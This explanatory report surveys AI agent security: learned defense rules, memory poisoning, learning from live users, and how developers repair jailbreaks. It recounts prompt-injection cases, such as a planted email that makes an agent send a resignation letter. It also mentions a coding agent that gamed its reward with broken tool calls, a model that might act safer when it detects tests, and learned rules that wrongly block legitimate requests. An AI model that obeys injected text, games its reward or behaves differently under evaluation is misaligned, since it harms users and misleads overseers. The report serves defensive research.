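Choi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Membrane, their own system, even though each entry in its memory describes both what to block and a similar request to allow. They built its memory from five kinds of attack and then exposed it to a sixth. Learning during use lowered the new attack's success in all 12 tests but increased refusals of harmless requests in 11. In the test with the largest improvement, a persuasion attack's success on agents fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from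 5.1% to 17.0%. (Retraining a classifier's weights on the same kind of data stopped more attacks but caused more wrongful refusals.)

### An independent test

Le and colleagues reported that SED cut the success rate of injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, from 49% to 0.42%. But according to Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, the released code for that test uses the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes to save, and no deployed agent would have an answer key. Noor and Jiang tested SED on AgentDojo with SED's judge deciding instead.

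In the main experiment, a hidden instruction got an agent in a simulated workplace chat to add an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly marked this as harmful, but the rules SED wrote were often too broad and treated adding people as suspicious even when the user had asked for it. The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people without this episode in its memory, but only 18 with it. Its performance on unrelated tasks didn't change, and it still resisted all 60 prompt injections. The attacker had made the agent much less useful without getting past the defense. After a period of harmless use, the agent completed about 60% to 65% of the legitimate requests, but SED never deleted the rule.

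Noor and Jiang tried two fixes. The first, based on Membrane, shows SED a similar but legitimate request while SED writes a rule. The second tests each new rule on invented legitimate requests before saving it. In a separate set of runs, the agent completed 52% of legitimate requests with neither fix, 82% with the first and 88% with the second. The agent still sometimes refused a request that the rule explicitly allowed.

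This attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted the injections that Noor and Jiang tried, so SED had no failure to learn from. Five more direct attempts to corrupt SED also failed. But SED can learn bad rules without an attacker, because its judge sometimes marked ordinary actions, such as adding a colleague, as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

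### When an attacker writes the notes

SED and Membrane save only lessons about attacks. Most agents with a memory also save facts and preferences, which can come from web pages and emails as well as from the user. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical email that falsely claims the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on. A fresh start lets an attacker retry against a frozen model, but it also clears away the attacker's text, which saved notes can preserve.

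Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. They poisoned all five, though some were much more vulnerable than others.

The design of an agent's memory strongly affects how easily attackers can poison it. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Malicious instructions got into OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time and into Hermes's 67% of the time. Once saved, they influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Averaged across the types of attack, roughly 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes succeeded from start to finish. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into every session, which helps it remember useful things but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw uses its memory only when it runs a search.

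These figures may be too high for newer models, since most of Noor and Jiang's injections also worked on GPT-OSS-120B. Some earlier results deserve more caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that a study reporting over 95% success at planting malicious entries mostly used idealized settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes another attack that worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, which a memory system could prevent by deleting duplicates.

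Part of the weakness is that agents rank memories by similarity to the current task without checking whether the source is trustworthy (*The Price of Safety*, 2026). Developers can filter text before an agent saves it, but existing filters miss many attacks. The best of four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks that contained recognizable commands but only 42% of those that looked like ordinary information. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters do much worse when an entry is harmful only in combination with others or in a particular context.

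Recording where each memory came from may work better. Choi and colleagues simulated an attacker who could write entries directly into Membrane's memory. At the highest poisoning rate they tried, refusals of harmless requests rose to 32.1%. When they gave entries from unvetted sources a tenth of the normal weight, Membrane stopped retrieving the poisoned ones and refusals fell to 10.8%, the same as with a clean memory. Poisoning hardly increased the success of jailbreaks, with or without the reduced weight. But an agent that discounts unvetted sources will also learn less from honest emails and web pages.

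### How saved notes compare with human learning

Saved notes are a good substitute for the kind of learning that people can put into words, and in some ways they are better. The protection that people got from a short text about misinformation had halved after eight days, but a saved rule is unchanged a year later, and a developer can copy it to other agents. Rules can also cover attacks that differ from the one that prompted them. Choi and colleagues built Membrane's memory from one kind of attack and tested it on others. It kept 87% to 88% of the overall score it had on the original kind, which counts both attacks blocked and harmless requests allowed. KataGo's repairs did much worse against new ring attacks.

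Notes are a poorer substitute for habit. A person who has closed thousands of pop-ups closes the next one without consulting a rule, but an agent has to find the right note each time and then follow it, even if its training favors a different response. Le and colleagues describe an agent that said it couldn't provide an attack on a database and then wrote one as an example.

An agent also needs a way to find out that it has made a mistake. SED learns nothing from an attack that its judge misses, and it writes no new rule after a wrongful refusal. A person who became too suspicious to add a colleague to a chat would soon hear the colleague complain. Membrane can learn from wrongful refusals, but in their tests Choi and colleagues paired every attack with a similar harmless request, and a deployed system would not have that help.

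## Would models that keep learning in deployment be harder to exploit?

Models that keep learning in deployment would probably not be harder to exploit unless developers controlled what they learned. A model whose weights changed with use might stop falling for a repeated trick sooner. But it would also learn from attackers, and it could lose some of its safety training even if every user were honest. There is little direct evidence because few companies update a model's weights from live use.

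### How a model can learn from its users

The coding company Cursor is one that does. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor sees many acceptances and rejections.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how these change the weights, using a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected score for showing it is

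0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor's scoring favors showing a code suggestion only if programmers would accept it more than a quarter of the time. Training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. Cursor then sends the new version to users and collects fresh data from them. In 2025, this step took one and a half to two hours per round. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

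Cursor now does something similar with Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. In each round, Cursor turns billions of tokens of usage data into scores, adjusts all the weights and tests the result before release. In a trial with users, Composer's code stayed in their projects 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

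Neither model learns during a conversation. The weights stay frozen for a few hours, and then Cursor replaces them for everyone. This is the usual cycle of training, testing and release, but hundreds of times faster.

### Why most developers avoid it

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that in December 2025, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. The leading labs disagree about how much this matters. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team at OpenAI that trains its reasoning models, said in a 2026 interview that the field hadn't solved continual learning. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he says a model may start out more useful to a company than most new employees, but then stays about equally useful while the employees learn. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that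 fixed weights had made alignment easier, and suggested that doing without continual learning might be one way to make AI systems safe.

The best-known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, so new training can overwrite earlier learning. People forget too, but more gradually. Transformer explains that the brain's hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, but this adds to the cost of each update. Privacy is another obstacle. Dubois points out that a model used across a company might learn things from one employee that another isn't allowed to see.

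Forgetting could make a model easier to exploit, because its training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that nothing keeps this safety training separate, so a model that learns aggressively from use could gradually lose it.

Developers have already seen training change behavior they didn't mean to change. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe a model that mentioned goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. More worryingly, training on one narrow kind of bad behavior has made models misbehave more broadly. Developers chose the data in these cases, whereas a model that learned from live use would get its data from whoever used it.

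### What went wrong with Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of the danger of learning from the public, though the case is less clear than its reputation suggests. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, with the persona of a young American woman. The company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would tailor its speech to each of them (Fortune, 2016). Users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it soon began posting its own. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

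Many of Tay's worst tweets required no learning, because users told it to "repeat after me" and it repeated what they wrote. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built in this ability or Tay learned it, but a bot with frozen weights and the same function would have posted the same things.

Tay also wrote some offensive tweets itself. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also describes Tay as parroting users at first and later generating its own offensive tweets. Users may have taught Tay these claims, but Microsoft had also trained it on public data that could have contained them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure came from learning after launch. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had talked with millions of people, apparently without a major incident,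 so Tay's failure probably depended a lot on who was talking to it.

### Learning the wrong lesson

An attacker might teach a modern model to suggest insecure code by giving it false feedback. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the model learns to suggest code only if users accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain insecure piece of code 10% of the time, so the model learns not to suggest it. An attacker then sets up accounts that always accept it. If these accounts supply a share f of the feedback on that code, the overall acceptance rate is 0.1(1 − f) + f. This passes 25% once f is more than one sixth, and the model starts suggesting the insecure code to everyone.

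An attacker couldn't easily supply a sixth of the feedback on a common task when the model gets 400 million requests a day. But for a rarely used programming library, a few dozen accounts might be enough, because the attacker only needs to outnumber the few people who use it. This example is invented, and Cursor's real reward is more complicated. A company could also ignore feedback from suspicious accounts.

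The failures Cursor has described came from flaws in its reward, with no attacker involved. At first, Cursor discarded examples where Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because that let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no points for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it scored the model.

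Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users are trying to get work done and notice when the model doesn't help. That seems right for a coding agent that stops writing code, but relying on users to object is a poor safeguard against jailbreaks, because a user who has jailbroken a model is happy with the result.

Honest users could also teach a model to refuse less often. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that learns from whether users are satisfied. When it refuses to help with an attack technique, some users reply, many of them truthfully, that they are security professionals who need the technique to test a system. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns that complying usually satisfies users, and it refuses less and less.

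This is a scenario and not a measurement, so it doesn't show how quickly refusals would erode in a real product, or whether they would. But the mechanism is plausible, because a criminal posing as a security professional will be as pleased with the help as a real one, and the victim gives no feedback. (An attacker who knew how CodeBot learned could also plan a whole series of requests around it, as the seller did with the buyer who learned from past prices.)

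### Updating only the guard

A developer can avoid some of these problems by freezing the main model and letting only its safety classifier learn. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AdaptiveGuard* with a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Their classifier labels each prompt safe or unsafe. It also measures how much the prompt differs from its training examples, and a large difference triggers an update. The update changes only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

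The researchers used ten known types of jailbreak, such as translating a harmful request into Zulu or writing it in Base64, a way of encoding text. For each type, they gave the guard about 50 examples, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others. The guard typically reached its best performance after two updates, though the slowest case took 38. On ordinary prompts, its F1 score, which reflects both missed threats and false alarms, stayed at about 85%. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the score was 80%, probably because the updates overwrote some of the guard's earlier training.

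These conditions were favorable because the guard learned only from prompts that the researchers had built as attacks, so every example was correctly labeled. In real use, most unusual prompts are harmless. Judging from the published figures, the guard flagged about 95% of attacks as unusual, along with 3% to 4% of ordinary prompts. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, it would flag over 30 ordinary messages for every attack it caught. Someone would have to sort the flagged messages before the guard learned from them, or it would learn to block harmless requests.

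The real false alarm rate could be even higher, because the guard's main training examples were all shorter than 100 characters. If a customer pastes in a long email, the message might look unusual.

Yang and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately sends misleading prompts. If every update teaches the guard to block something, such an attacker could probably make it overcautious but would have trouble teaching it to let attacks through. That would leave the guard much better off than CodeBot, whose feedback favors saying yes.

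### What live learning could add

The strongest argument for live learning is speed. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes how, after an AI agent makes a mistake, someone usually edits the prompt and closes the support ticket, and eventually the same kind of mistake comes back. With a new version every five hours, a lesson from one user could protect everyone the same day, as long as someone noticed the attack.

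Live learning could also give a model local knowledge. A clerk who has paid a company's bills for years knows what its suppliers' invoices look like, and may spot a fake without being able to say why. Saved notes can hold some of this knowledge, but Gradient Flow argues that expertise often lies in repeated examples and small judgments that are hard to write down as rules. Each company could have its own set of LoRA weights, which by Transformer's estimate needs only about as much memory as a short phone video.

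Copies that learned from different users would also come to differ, so an attacker who practiced on one couldn't be sure that the same trick would work on another. But this protection may be weak, because all the copies would start from the same weights. Even Go programs trained by different teams shared KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones.

A developer can't get all of these benefits from one design. Cursor has one model that learns from all its users, which spreads lessons quickly but keeps all copies the same. If each copy learned only from its own user, the copies would differ, but each would have to learn about a trick for itself, much as people do.

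| | One model learns from everyone | Each copy learns from its own user |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits when one user's agent learns a trick | Everyone, after the next update | That user |
| Who suffers if an attacker teaches it something harmful | Everyone | That user |
| Can attackers practice on their own copy? | Yes, until the next update | Yes, but the result is less likely to carry over |
| What safety testers have to check | Each new version | A different version for every user |

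### Testing a model that keeps changing

If a model's weights keep changing, its safety test results gradually go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers should ideally test a model after every change, but consider this infeasible when changes are frequent and differ between users. The filters around the model also go out of date, because developers set them up for the released version, and these filters may miss new kinds of failure.

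Cursor can test each version of Composer because it releases one at a time. But its tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle, and checking that a model still codes well is much easier than checking that nobody can trick it. Finding a new attack on KataGo, for example, could take hundreds of GPU-days.

A model that keeps learning can also learn from being tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that a model might come to recognize the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and behave more cautiously when it gets them, which would make it look safer than it is.

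Learning in deployment would also make it harder to say who was responsible for a failure. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally, although its developer had trained it not to. The developer understands the model but didn't cause the change, and the insurance agent who caused it couldn't have been expected to notice. The same problem would arise if a small business's AI agent gradually learned to trust fake invoices.

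### Middle courses

One proposal is to limit how far a model can drift from the version that testers approved, and to retest it if it exceeds that limit. Each update has to be compared with the approved version rather than the previous one, because an attacker could otherwise move the model a long way in small steps. Choosing what to measure is also hard, because a model could behave almost exactly as before on average but very differently on one dangerous subject.

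Developers could also keep safety behavior in weights that never change and let other weights learn. Google's experimental Titans design has a similar split, though its purpose is better memory. Its main model stays frozen while a small memory module updates its own weights in response to surprising input. But surprising input can easily be false, and a change in the memory module could still affect whether the whole system refuses a request. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which proposes both drift limits and this kind of separation, says neither is fully developed.

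A simpler option is to keep what a system learns in readable text, such as saved notes and revised instructions. Attackers can poison these too, but a person can read a change before approving it and delete it later if it proves harmful. Nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a model's weights. A developer could go back to an earlier version, but would lose everything useful the model had learned since. Gradient Flow expects text-based learning to spread first for these reasons, and guesses that weight updates will begin with high-volume, valuable work where the feedback is clear. Tests provide clear feedback on code, but manipulation is harder to detect because a successful attack often looks like an interaction that satisfied the user.

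For systems whose weights do change, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a model learns as well as how it behaves on release. Testers would run copies through long simulated histories, some of them with attackers, and see how easily the copies picked up dangerous habits. After release, monitors would try to predict how each copy would change. These predictions may be unreliable, because a model's answers affect what its users do next, which affects what it learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest starting with systems that learn through context and saved notes, which are already in wide use.

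## How fast do developers repair a deployed model, and do the repairs last?

Developers can repair a deployed model within days once they know about an exploit, and OpenAI has fixed two serious flaws within one business day. Repairs usually hold against the attack that prompted them. But expert attackers keep finding new attacks, even on the best-defended models, and an unreported exploit can keep working indefinitely.

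### From exploit to repair

The developer first has to learn of the exploit, perhaps from a user, an outside researcher, its own testers or its monitoring system. It then reproduces the attack, because a screenshot of a harmful answer doesn't show how often the attack works or what else it can make the model do. Reproducing the attack also lets the developer test the repair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reproducing, mitigating and retesting each reported jailbreak.

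The developer can choose among several fixes, and most of them leave the main model's weights alone.

| Fix | What the developer does | New weights in the main model? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Takes the model offline or limits who can use it | No | Honest users lose it too |
| Instructions | Edits the text the model reads before each conversation | No | The model may not follow them |
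| Other software | Changes what an agent can reach, or closes an ordinary security hole | No | Does not change how the model responds to a trick |
| Safety classifier | Trains a better filter for requests and answers | No, only in the classifier | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacks that succeed against it, so that they stop working | Yes | Needs more training and testing, and may change other behavior |
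| New model | Replaces the old model | Yes | May bring new flaws |

Fixes outside the weights are usually quicker, because a developer can rewrite an instruction in minutes, while new weights need training and new safety tests. OpenAI uses the model's instructions to specify when an agent must ask the user for confirmation, partly so that it can update these rules quickly.

Before releasing a fix, the developer needs to check that the attack now fails, that harmless requests still get through and that earlier repairs still work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions tests of the last kind, in which the company tried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra.

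In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. By exploiting these flaws and hijacking the agent, CAISI's team could take over the agent's computer for that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the repair took one day but does not describe the method. The attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, and fixing those was probably much faster than retraining the agent to resist hijacking.

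Repairs to OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took longer. From May to August 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked prototypes of these safeguards while OpenAI strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further.

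All of these are repairs that OpenAI chose to write about, so the typical repair may well be slower.

### Attacking your own agent

A developer doesn't have to wait for an outsider to find an exploit. ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its built-in agent can read pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had retrained this agent after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that works roughly like this:

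1. OpenAI trains a language model to write prompt injections, using reinforcement learning, which makes successful behavior more likely.
2. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model tries a draft in a simulator. The simulator runs the Atlas agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model revises the draft and tries again, often several times.
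4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed.
5. It releases the new weights to all Atlas users. It also uses the records of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards around the model.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

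OpenAI has some advantages over outside attackers. It can read reasoning that it hides from the public, and it has far more computing power than most criminals. The attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. If OpenAI sees a real attack, it can feed the technique into the same loop.

The loop resembles the KataGo arms race, in which new attacks kept succeeding. OpenAI likewise calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. It also asks users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, to give it narrow tasks, and to check carefully when the agent asks for confirmation. These checks may be a weak defense, because people tune out warnings that are rarely followed by harm.

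OpenAI's announcement doesn't include attack success rates from before and after the update, or the time between discovery and release. The company's later models resist known prompt injections much better. In one of OpenAI's tests, which hides instructions in search results and the output of other tools, GPT-5.1 scored 42%, GPT-5.2 57%, GPT-5.4 70% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91%. So repairs seem to accumulate from one model to the next, but OpenAI already knew about these attacks, and a new one might succeed more often.

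### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 under much more pressure. It released the model on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

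On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic mentions no change to Fable 5's weights.

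Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, but the repair may have taken much less time. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready, but it announced the result on June 30, so the repair took at most 18 days from the government's order. Anthropic spent part of that time going over the evidence with the government and Amazon, and CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. The government also had to make its decision, which evidently depended on who would be using the model as well as on the technical fix. On June 26, it allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

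The suspension took effect at once and stopped all attacks on the model, but it also cut off every honest customer. It may not have prevented much harm, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if the finding is right, attackers could have got the same help from other models throughout the suspension.

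Attackers can retry, so a 99% success rate can offer less protection than it seems to. Anthropic says that in the rare failures, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to them.

### Old attacks and new ones

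Developers can usually stop a particular attack once they have a copy of it. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. An attacker using this jailbreak could complete 10% of the tasks with OpenAI's existing safeguards on, and none after OpenAI added more.

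UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each one. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. Unlike criminals, its testers could read OpenAI's exact policies and the monitoring model's reasoning, and immediately see how the classifiers had labeled each message, so their times are a low estimate of how long an equally skilled outsider would need.

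Repairs have made some models much harder to break. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get the first to answer a wide range of questions about biological weapons, using an already public technique. The second took more than seven hours and a new technique, or about 40 times as much effort. UK AISI still succeeded, as it had with every system it had tested.

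These are two individual systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, and progress elsewhere was slower. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, a single model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on the attackers as well as the defense, and he says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress.

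Making a model smarter does not by itself make it much safer. UK AISI compared models' scores on a scientific reasoning test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes improvements in resistance mainly to companies' work on defenses, such as extra classifiers and safety training. This suggests that repairs last only as long as a company keeps working on them. If a company has released a model's weights for download, users can easily remove its safeguards.

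UK AISI sees some value in temporary repairs. If a new model's safeguards hold for a year, the rest of society has a year to prepare before cheaper, less protected models can do the same things.

### What a jailbreak costs

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI compared four companies' leading models under identical conditions. For the report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them in over 100 million ways. (Two of the team, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, had earlier worked on the attacks against KataGo.) The team tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced tester had picked.

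The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-picked attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
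| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that a public search could find the components of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes.

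The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work is probably below about three in 1,000, so hundreds of thousands of the more than 100 million combinations could still work. The expert's failure to find a working attack among 500 is stronger evidence, because the expert's choices worked much more often than random ones on the weaker models.

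Much of the hundredfold gap between companies comes from how much repair work they have done. Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest models' results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic and OpenAI deployed in mid-2025. Every weakness the researchers found was of a known type with a known defense. So the flaws in Grok and Gemini remained because SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google had not applied defenses their competitors already used.

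Repairing one part of a model's defenses may also do little to strengthen the rest. The expert-picked attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Companies patch the exact wording of jailbreaks that circulate widely, but Timm and colleagues found that the ideas behind them often still work in a new form.

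The leaderboard leaves out attackers who adapt to the model's responses. Such attackers have repeatedly beaten defenses that passed tests with fixed attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI found some in each. Finding one in GPT-5.5 took about six hours, Digital Today reported. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the repair worked.

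OpenAI's newer models seem to be harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that in its own tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only refusals by the model itself, and the classifiers around it can stop some of the remaining requests. OpenAI chose the tests, so the improvement doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to jailbreak the model.

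### The cost to honest users

Repairs often block more harmless requests too, as SED's saved rules did. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, a jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifier will reach only harmless or borderline material. Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model. The new classifier flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't published how much more often, though it says it will keep working to reduce these mistakes.

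The extra refusals can add up. Suppose a developer makes 20 repairs, and each wrongly blocks a different 0.5% of harmless requests. Together they block 10%. The developer then has to make the old filters more precise or remove those it no longer needs, and each change could allow an old exploit to work again.

Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model, which reduces the harm to honest users. Similarly, when OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block a prompt, the user can easily retry it on a less capable model. Those safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as the ones on earlier models.

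Developers can also give trusted people looser safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on writing code to prove that a software vulnerability is real, which defenders do to decide what to fix first. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under the looser ones that OpenAI offers to approved security teams. The standard safeguards therefore stop nearly all of this work, for unapproved defenders as well as criminals.

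Better training can sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake. OpenAI tests how its models respond to biology requests without the classifiers around them:

| Model | Safe responses to the most dangerous requests | Safe responses to requests with both good and bad uses | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
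| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

OpenAI cut wrongful refusals from about 30% in GPT-5.4 to 1% in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the models also became slightly less safe. GPT-6 Astra was then much safer, though it wrongly refused about one more harmless request per 100. It does better than GPT-5.4 in all three columns, so the tradeoff between safety and usefulness isn't fixed.

The table also shows that a newer model can be weaker than the one it replaces. Some repairs don't carry over automatically to a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol has classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content, and OpenAI has to train these separately for each model because the patterns differ between models.

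### Exploits that nobody reports

A quick repair helps only once someone has noticed the exploit. Suppose attackers use a jailbreak for 60 days before the developer finds out, and the fix then takes two days. Halving the repair time would cut the time attackers can use the jailbreak from 62 days to 61, while halving the detection time would cut it to 32.

Developers look for attacks by monitoring how people use their models. In a deliberately difficult test, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 95% of the high-risk biology cases and 81% of the cybersecurity ones. People who are still developing a jailbreak may be easier to catch than people who use someone else's finished one, because they leave a longer trail of failed attempts. By the end of its work with OpenAI in 2025, UK AISI was triggering so many warnings while it searched for universal jailbreaks that OpenAI, which had switched off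 bans for the testers, would probably have banned a real attacker.

Outside researchers find many jailbreaks but often have nowhere to report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific channels for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

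The channels that do exist have problems of their own. To report a jailbreak for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to OpenAI or Anthropic, a researcher has to get into a special program and sign a confidentiality agreement. These agreements may prevent the researcher from warning other companies whose models have the same flaw, so one company could repair it while the others remain exposed. Some researchers publish their jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers can use them until the developer responds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has both inside experience and a stake in how this system works.)

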